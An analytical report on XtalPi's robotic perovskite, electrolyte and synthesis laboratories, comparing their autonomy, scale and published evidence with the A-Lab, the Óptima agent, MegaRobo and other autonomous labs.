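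XtalPi says its perovskite platform extracts recipes from the literature, recommends new settings and tests them with robots. *Agentic Robotic Boxes for Perovskite Solar Cell Fabrication with Recipe Language Model* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system. Researchers at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University led the project, and the paper acknowledges support from the "XtaiPi Future Materials Pilot Platform", apparently a misspelling of XtalPi. The project's best cell reached an efficiency of 27.0% in the laboratory and 26.5% when certified, while XtalPi reports 27.0% and 26.51%. These are probably the same result, although neither document confirms this. If so, a large academic collaboration shares the credit with XtalPi.

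The loop starts with a language model that Chen and colleagues trained on recipes from more than 60,000 perovskite studies. The model generates a recipe, including specifics such as the proportion of cesium and how fast to spin the sample. Software translates it into commands for 11 connected robotic boxes. The first seven mix the ingredients, spin the liquid into a thin film and heat it until it crystallizes, all without moisture or oxygen. Three vacuum chambers add further layers, and the last box takes measurements.

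Cameras check how well the film covers the surface, and X-ray diffraction detects leftover lead iodide, a sign of incomplete conversion. The electrical test shines a lamp on the finished cell and measures the current at a range of voltages. Three numbers from this test give the efficiency:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{J_{SC} \times V_{OC} \times FF}{P_{in}}$$

The short-circuit current density, J_SC, is the current per unit of area when the voltage is zero. The open-circuit voltage, V_OC, is the voltage when no current flows. The fill factor, FF, measures how close the cell comes to delivering both at once, and P_in is the power of the incoming light. A low current often indicates a poor film, while a low voltage suggests charges are recombining at defects before leaving the cell.

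The software pairs each recipe with its measurements and a written explanation of the result. These pairs become new training data, and the retrained model suggests the next recipes. The work went through four stages:

| Stage | Cells made | Added to the search | Best efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,680 | Perovskite ingredients and processing | 17.4% |
| 2 | 25,280 | Additives and a layer that collects positive charge | About 23% |
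| 3 | 9,460 | Treatments for the top surface | 25.6% |
| 4 | 8,344 | Separate tuning of the charge-collecting layer | 27.0% |

In stage 4 the typical voltage rose from about 1.15 to 1.20 volts. That increase alone would have taken the best cell from 25.6% to about 26.7%, so it accounts for most of the final gain.

The table also shows why the model's contribution is hard to measure. The best efficiency rose each time the search gained a new group of ingredients or treatments, and researchers already knew that several of these worked. Chen and colleagues did not run the same robots with recipes from human experts or from Bayesian optimization, which would have separated the effect of the model from the effect of making 50,764 cells. They also say the closed loop is "at the software level", in the retraining of the model, and do not report how often a person edited a recipe before the robots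 made it.

### How the efficiencies compare

XtalPi reports certified efficiencies of 26.51% for small devices and 22.74% for large ones, but does not give their areas. Larger devices tend to be less efficient because defects and uneven films are more likely on a large surface, and because current loses energy as it travels further. XtalPi calls both devices "modules", meaning several connected cells, but the small one is probably a single cell if it is the one in the paper.

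pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) reports the July 2026 edition of the field's standard record tables. ChinaTechNews' *China's Perovskite Solar Farm Outperforms Silicon System in Industrial Test* (2026) adds a larger panel from August. Its output of 158.4 watts at 22% efficiency implies an area of about 0.72 square metres under standard test light.

| Perovskite device | Area | Efficiency |
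|---|---|---|
| XtalPi, small | Not stated | 26.51% |
| Hainan University cell | 0.05 cm² | 28.0% |
| XtalPi, large | Not stated | 22.74% |
| RenShine Solar and Nanjing University module | 0.08 m² | 22.1% |
| Panel by a team led by Nanjing University | About 0.72 m² | 22% |

The small device is about 1.5 percentage points below the record, which is a strong result for robots. XtalPi's 22.74% for the large device can't count as a record without a stated area. It would beat the module records in the table if the device measured at least 0.08 square metres, but "large-area" in a laboratory can mean the size of a playing card. *Autonomous closed-loop framework for reproducible perovskite solar cells* describes another closed-loop system that reached 23.49% on 21.4 square centimetres.

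### The JinkoSolar line

XtalPi's next step is the tandem cell, which puts a perovskite layer on top of silicon. The perovskite absorbs the bluer light and the silicon absorbs the redder light that passes through, so a tandem can outperform either material alone. pv magazine Australia's *JinkoSolar pushes on perovskite-silicon tandem solar with new partnership* (January 2026) reported that XtalPi would form a joint venture with JinkoSolar, a large Chinese solar manufacturer. The companies have since established it, and a post on the investor platform Longport puts its registered capital at RMB184 million and JinkoSolar's share at 60%.

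The venture is building a 1,000-square-metre experimental line. XtalPi will develop the AI that chooses recipes, and JinkoSolar will lead commercialization. The line is designed to make at least 1,000 cells a day, but XtalPi was still setting it up in August 2026. At that rate, it would take 51 days to make as many cells as Chen and colleagues made in their whole project. Megaproject's *Power Plant News* describes a Singapore laboratory, run by the solar company GCL, that already exceeds that rate, making about 1,800 one-inch cells a day, although tandems probably take more steps.

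JinkoSolar has continued to set efficiency records. It had reached 34.76% with a tandem cell before the partnership. *JinkoSolar claims 35.24% efficiency for perovskite-silicon tandem solar cell* (2026) reports that the company announced 35.24% in November 2026. There is no evidence that the joint venture produced the newer cell. JinkoSolar expects mass production of tandem cells within about three years of the agreement.

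XtalPi says its perovskite platform has cut each round of optimization from several months to several hours, and the whole research cycle from four to six years to one to six months. Several hours is plausibly enough to make a cell and measure its efficiency, but far too short to show whether the cell lasts. A standard durability test for solar panels keeps them in hot, damp air for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. A loop trained only on quick tests could therefore favour cells that are efficient at first but degrade early. Durability is one of the venture's stated goals, so its models will need data from these slower tests or a reliable way to predict their results.

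### Selling automation to materials laboratories

XtalPi also sells equipment to materials researchers, and these customers often supply part of the loop themselves. One university has ordered a perovskite system that takes over after the film has formed. Its five modules move samples, deposit layers in a vacuum at two stages, cut the cell with a laser and run the electrical test. XtalPi describes no software that picks the next recipe, so the university's researchers presumably pick it. The system would save them a lot of handling and make their data more consistent, but it is not a complete closed loop.

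XtalPi also builds robotic systems for testing battery electrolytes, the liquids that carry ions between a battery's electrodes. Small changes in an electrolyte's salts, solvents and additives affect performance. According to its annual report, XtalPi delivered a robotic electrolyte platform to Peking University in 2024. A newer project, with Peking University, the Dalian Institute of Chemical Physics and others, covers both lithium-ion and sodium-ion batteries. The machines weigh solids and liquids, mix them at a controlled temperature, and measure conductivity and moisture. Moisture matters because water reacts with common lithium salts to form a corrosive acid. Researchers can use these tests to rule out bad mixtures quickly, but they still have to put the good ones in batteries and charge them hundreds of times.

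XtalPi says an electrolyte workstation for an unnamed university provides data for "autonomous experiment algorithms". This would be a closed loop if the algorithms then chose the next mixtures to test.

A planned project at Fudan University would come closer to a complete loop by combining automated preparation and measurement with AI that designs the experiments. It will make and analyze mesoporous materials, which have pores 2 to 50 nanometres wide and are useful as catalysts and for storing energy. XtalPi has signed the contract but has not reported any results.

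### What carries over from drugs

The most reusable part of the drug platform is the equipment for general laboratory work. Weighing powders, handling liquids, moving samples and keeping out air are much the same for drugs and batteries. XtalPi offers more than 30 functional modules that it can rearrange for different customers. The software for scheduling machines and coordinating agents can also be reused, as can Bayesian optimization, which needs only a list of settings and a result to improve.

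Moving from drug synthesis to materials usually requires different measurements. LCMS can show whether a reaction made the right molecule, but it doesn't measure how well a solar cell works. Perovskites also need spin-coaters, vacuum chambers and lasers, which drug synthesis doesn't use.

XtalPi's 500,000 reaction records are unlikely to help much with perovskite films either. A pure drug molecule is the same whichever route chemists used to make it, but perovskite films made from the same ingredients can be good or useless depending on the spinning speed and the heating. The models therefore have to learn the process as well as the composition. Chen and colleagues had to build that knowledge from other people's papers and their own cells, and their first 7,680 cells all stayed below 18% efficiency.

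The physics behind crystal prediction transfers better because it starts from the forces between atoms. XtalPi has used its solid-state methods in paid projects on battery materials, polymer composites and ceramic oxides. For perovskites, it uses quantum calculations to predict which energies electrons can have in a material and how easily charges move through it. These calculations can narrow down the ingredients before the robots start, but they do not determine how fast the robots should spin the film.

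## How XtalPi compares with other autonomous laboratories

Autonomous laboratories differ in how much their software decides, how many experiments they run, how many kinds they can do, and how much they publish. XtalPi's laboratories are large and varied. Their autonomy is harder to judge because XtalPi measures it on its own scale.

### Five levels of autonomy

In its interim results, XtalPi divides autonomous discovery into five levels:

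| Level | Name | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tools | Makes predictions but no decisions |
| 2 | Co-pilots | Helps with design and analysis while people stay in control |
| 3 | Agents | Completes parts of a workflow independently |
| 4 | Domain-specific autonomous | Completes a whole workflow within one field |
| 5 | General autonomous | Finds gaps in knowledge across many fields, then plans and does the research |

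XtalPi says it has reached level 4 in several settings, including Agentic HTE and Agentic Synthesis. The boundary between levels 3 and 4 is unclear. The filing's text says level 3 agents complete parts of a workflow, but the diagram beside it says they can complete workflows. XtalPi also sets no threshold, such as a maximum share of jobs that may need human help.

Agentic HTE fits level 4 better than Agentic Synthesis does, because it runs a whole cycle within a narrow field once a chemist has stated the goal. In Agentic Synthesis, a chemist has already chosen the molecules, and probably at least 30% of jobs still need a person to read a spectrum or set up a purification. Agentic Synthesis therefore seems to be at level 4 for easy molecules and level 3 for the rest.

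The same filing lists three constraints on autonomous discovery. XtalPi presents them as obstacles to more complex research, so they don't directly contradict a level 4 claim in a narrow field, but each has some bearing on it:

- High-quality data and reusable evaluation standards are in short supply. Without a shared standard, nobody outside the company can check which level a system has reached.
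- AI-generated research plans "have yet to be fully connected with real-world experimental execution". This is a small problem for Agentic HTE, which runs on equipment built for the purpose, and a larger one for synthesis, where people still do much of the workup.
- AI needs to improve at continuous learning, recursive improvement, transfer between fields and original discovery. The last two belong mostly to level 5. Continuous learning matters at level 4 as well, since a system that doesn't learn will repeat its mistakes in the next project.

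*Recent Progress in Autonomous Laboratories for Chemical Synthesis* (Jiang, Liu and Ke, 2025), a survey of the field, lists similar problems, including weak algorithms for complex chemistry, high costs and steps that still require people. In one example, an automated platform was making the cancer drug sonidegib when by-products from an early reaction disabled the catalyst in a later one. Experts had to add a purification step and change the order of the reactions.

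The survey appeared in 2025, before XtalPi launched its agents commercially, and a current agent might well diagnose the sonidegib problem. It would still need equipment to purify the intermediate. XtalPi is better placed than most laboratories to do this because it has purification machines and hundreds of chemists nearby.

### The A-Lab's disputed compounds

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, is the best-known case of an autonomous laboratory whose results were challenged. Its robots mix inorganic powders, heat them in furnaces and examine the products by X-ray diffraction. According to *Autonomous laboratories in China* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025), the A-Lab plans experiments using calculations, published literature and active learning, in which earlier results guide the choice of new experiments. In November 2023 the Berkeley team reported that the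 A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets (71%) in 17 days.

Chemists including Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University examined the data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The robots had made a product in most cases, and the dispute was largely about its identity. In about two-thirds of the claimed successes, the chemists argued, the product was probably a known compound in which different metals occupy the same positions at random, whereas in the predicted compound each metal has its own positions. The two structures can give very similar diffraction patterns, and only weak extra peaks distinguish the ordered one.

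A closed loop is therefore no more reliable than its final measurement. Drug chemists have an advantage over the A-Lab because NMR is good at distinguishing molecules made of the same atoms. Errors by the software that reads the spectra would still cause the same kind of problem. Palgrave and Schoop's group could find the A-Lab's problems because the Berkeley team had published its diffraction analysis.

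### A small campaign with a full record

*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller project in much more detail. Óptima is a language-model agent, developed mainly at the University of Toronto, that sets up and supervises Bayesian optimization. In one test, it controlled RoboChem-Flex, a low-cost robotic system that pumps chemicals through a reactor. The goal was to improve a light-driven reaction that attaches a trifluoromethyl group (a carbon atom with three fluorines) to a molecule.

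The agent turned the operator's files into a search over seven variables, including the catalyst, the amounts of reagents, the reaction time and the light intensity. The files allowed any intensity from 0 to 100%, but the agent found that the lamp had only five settings and used those. It first chose six varied experiments. Bayesian optimization then chose 14 that balanced yield against resource use, followed by three for yield alone. The best yield rose from 30.0% to 58.8% over these 23 experiments. Möller and colleagues also disclose three runs that they excluded because the chemical analysis failed.

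In an earlier campaign on the same equipment, people using Bayesian optimization reached a yield of 70.9% after 50 experiments. They had reached 63.9% by the time they had spent as much on consumables as the agent. The agent's campaign cost 13% less overall and used 39% as much starting material. People got the better yield, although the agent pursued two goals at once in most of its experiments.

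The agent also needed human help. The operator sent it 69 messages, or three for every valid experiment, and a technician had to confirm that the vials were in the right places before the chemistry could begin. The equipment stood idle for 94 of the 128 hours, mainly at night and during hardware preparation. This campaign might qualify as level 4 on XtalPi's scale, which defines that level as autonomous closed-loop optimization in a specific domain. A count of human interventions is more informative than the level, and XtalPi could publish one for Agentic HTE.

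In another test, Óptima mixed ethanol with a detergent to give droplets a particular shape on a surface. Two measurements failed because a light had shifted and the camera software could not find the droplet's edge. The agent's program recorded each failure as 180°, the worst possible result, so the optimizer began avoiding some of the most promising mixtures. The agent later recognized that it should have treated the failures as missing data and started a new campaign with only the valid results.

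XtalPi has to make the same distinction on a far larger scale, because most of its experimental records are failures. If a blocked needle kept a successful reaction from being detected, the model would be trained on a success wrongly recorded as a failure.

There is also some doubt that language-model agents learn from experimental results. Möller and colleagues cite a study by Gupta and others that randomly shuffled the results before giving them to an agent. The agent's performance barely changed, so it must have been choosing experiments mostly from what it had learned in training. Adding a statistical step that chose experiments based on the real results improved performance. A system can therefore run every stage of a closed loop without the results affecting what it does next. XtalPi could rule this out for Agentic HTE by running the same test.

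Möller and colleagues cite a second warning, from a catalysis experiment that Andrew Cooper and others reported in July 2026. The chemists spent 34.7 hours reasoning across 160 experiments, while an agent needed about one hour and ran experiments twice as fast. But the agent concentrated on a narrow group of recipes and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught, and the chemists found a more active catalyst.

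RoboChem-Flex has fixed checks that its agent cannot override. The system accepts one campaign at a time and rejects conditions that the equipment cannot handle. Möller and colleagues argue that agents with more control over laboratories should remain subject to such checks and to explicit human authorization. These checks mainly prevent accidents and wasted runs. Screening orders for toxins, explosives or illegal drugs is a separate task that matters more for a company making molecules for outside customers than for a laboratory improving its own reaction.

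### Commercial rivals

MegaRobo, a Chinese company founded in 2016, also sells laboratory automation and runs its own laboratory. It is stronger in biology than in synthetic chemistry, with products such as a cell-imaging instrument and a cell-culture system. It raised $200 million in November 2026, bringing its total funding to $600 million (Dotson, 2026, *China-based AI robotics biotech firm MegaRobo raises $200M to accelerate scientific discovery*).

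At MegaRobo's laboratory in Suzhou, agents direct robot arms, incubators and liquid-handling machines, and use each result to decide what to try next. The company says a team of eight completed 56 rounds of antibody experiments there in four months, or about one every two days, according to China Daily's *MegaRobo tech boost for scientific research* (2026). Over that period, the accuracy of predictions of properties such as stability and binding strength rose from about 70% to 90%.

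MegaRobo's founder estimates that comparable work would normally take 40 to 50 people three to four years. If he is right, the system reduced the labour by a factor of 45 to 75, but this is not a measured comparison. The number of antibodies tested in each round is also unclear, so the 56 rounds can't be converted into a number of experiments.

China Daily reports that MegaRobo has served more than 1,000 customers, while XtalPi has supplied its semi-standardized synthesis workstation to 13. MegaRobo's total covers hospitals, universities and manufacturers across all of its products, and presumably includes customers that bought a single instrument as well as those that bought a whole laboratory.

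In the United States, Lila Sciences combines AI with robotic laboratories. On 1 December 2026 Amazon committed up to $100 million to Discovery Labs, which pairs its own researchers with Lila's systems to test coolants, fuels, packaging and quantum materials, Newsroom America reported. It is unclear how much of the money will go to Lila, but the project shows that a large company will pay for the kind of work XtalPi is trying to sell outside drug discovery.

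Warp Sciences could become a more direct competitor to XtalPi's synthesis service. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's former head of science, launched the company in October 2026 with $215 million, at a valuation of $865 million. According to *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M* (Stanciuc, 2026), it plans an automated American laboratory for drug chemistry that is now outsourced to China. XtalPi has sold synthesis since 2021, which gives it a long head start, but some American customers may prefer a domestic supplier.

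### What counts as a reaction

Most companies report their data volumes, which makes the figures tempting to compare. Molecule.one, a Polish company that develops AI for chemistry, has run about 200,000 reactions involving about 30,000 products. *Scaling High-Throughput Experimentation Unlocks Robust Reaction-Outcome Prediction* describes the campaign, which used microlitre volumes and three common types of reaction. The resulting dataset was more than four times the size of the largest one previously disclosed to the public.

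XtalPi reports more than 50,000 yields a month. If each came from a separate reaction, XtalPi would match Molecule.one's total in about four months. But counts of products, reactions and data points can differ widely for the same work. Suppose a laboratory tries to make one molecule under 24 sets of conditions, measures the yield of each reaction twice and records six process values per reaction. It could correctly report one product, 24 reactions, 48 yields or 144 process values.

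The variety of reactions matters as well as the total number. Molecule.one ran about seven reactions per product, so its models were trained on many different molecules. A laboratory that ran 50,000 reactions on 500 products would learn much more about conditions and much less about how the starting molecules affect the result. XtalPi does not say how many products or reaction types its monthly yields cover.

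Molecule.one's models scored between 70% and 86% on ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen successful reaction above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 50%. AiFChem's 85% for Suzuki reactions is the share of predictions that were correct, and it was measured on different molecules, so the two results do not show which company has the better model. Molecule.one also found that predictions improved predictably with more data, a pattern that held for one reaction type up to 100,000 reactions. This supports XtalPi's strategy of running as many experiments as it can.

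Speed is easier to achieve when the reactions are alike. Li and colleagues describe a Chinese microfluidic system, which moves liquids through tiny channels, that can screen up to 10,000 reactions a day. XtalPi's agents run about that many a week. The microfluidic system specializes in light-driven reactions that finish within seconds, while XtalPi's laboratories handle many more kinds of chemistry.

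### Private scale and public evidence

The table compares the laboratories on the four measures. Blank cells are unknown.

| Laboratory | What the software decides | Reported scale | Range of work | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XtalPi | Routes, conditions and next experiments | Over 10,000 synthesis experiments a week | Over 20 categories of research | Some methods and test results |
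| A-Lab | Recipes and further attempts | 58 targets in 17 days | Inorganic powders | Paper and diffraction analysis |
| La Agente Óptima | Search design and next experiments | 23 valid experiments in five days | Flow chemistry; also liquid mixtures | Raw data, failed runs and optimization software |
| MegaRobo | Next experiments | 56 rounds in four months | Mainly biology; also manufacturing | |
| Lila Sciences | | | Coolants, fuels, packaging and quantum materials | |
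| Molecule.one | | About 200,000 reactions | Three reaction types | Conference paper |

XtalPi has good commercial reasons to keep its data private. It calls the data a "data moat", and a competitor could train a model on published records without paying for the experiments. Customers also want their unpatented molecules kept secret. But without the data, outsiders cannot look for mislabeled failures, check how varied the reactions are or test whether the models work on new molecules.

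Academic projects are usually easier to check and repeat. Jiang and colleagues describe a University of Glasgow programming language for chemistry that lets different machines follow the same procedure. Researchers tested it in four laboratories on three common types of reaction. Anyone can also reanalyze Óptima's raw data. But a single campaign of 23 experiments on one reaction doesn't show how often the agent would do as well, and a university may not be able to afford hundreds more.

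A company can let outsiders test its predictions without publishing everything. MegaRobo is launching Poreva Open, a protein-design contest open to any AI model, and will test more than 10,000 designs in its laboratory. XtalPi could do something similar by running a few thousand new reactions, keeping the results secret while other groups submit predictions, and then publishing all the results, including the failures.
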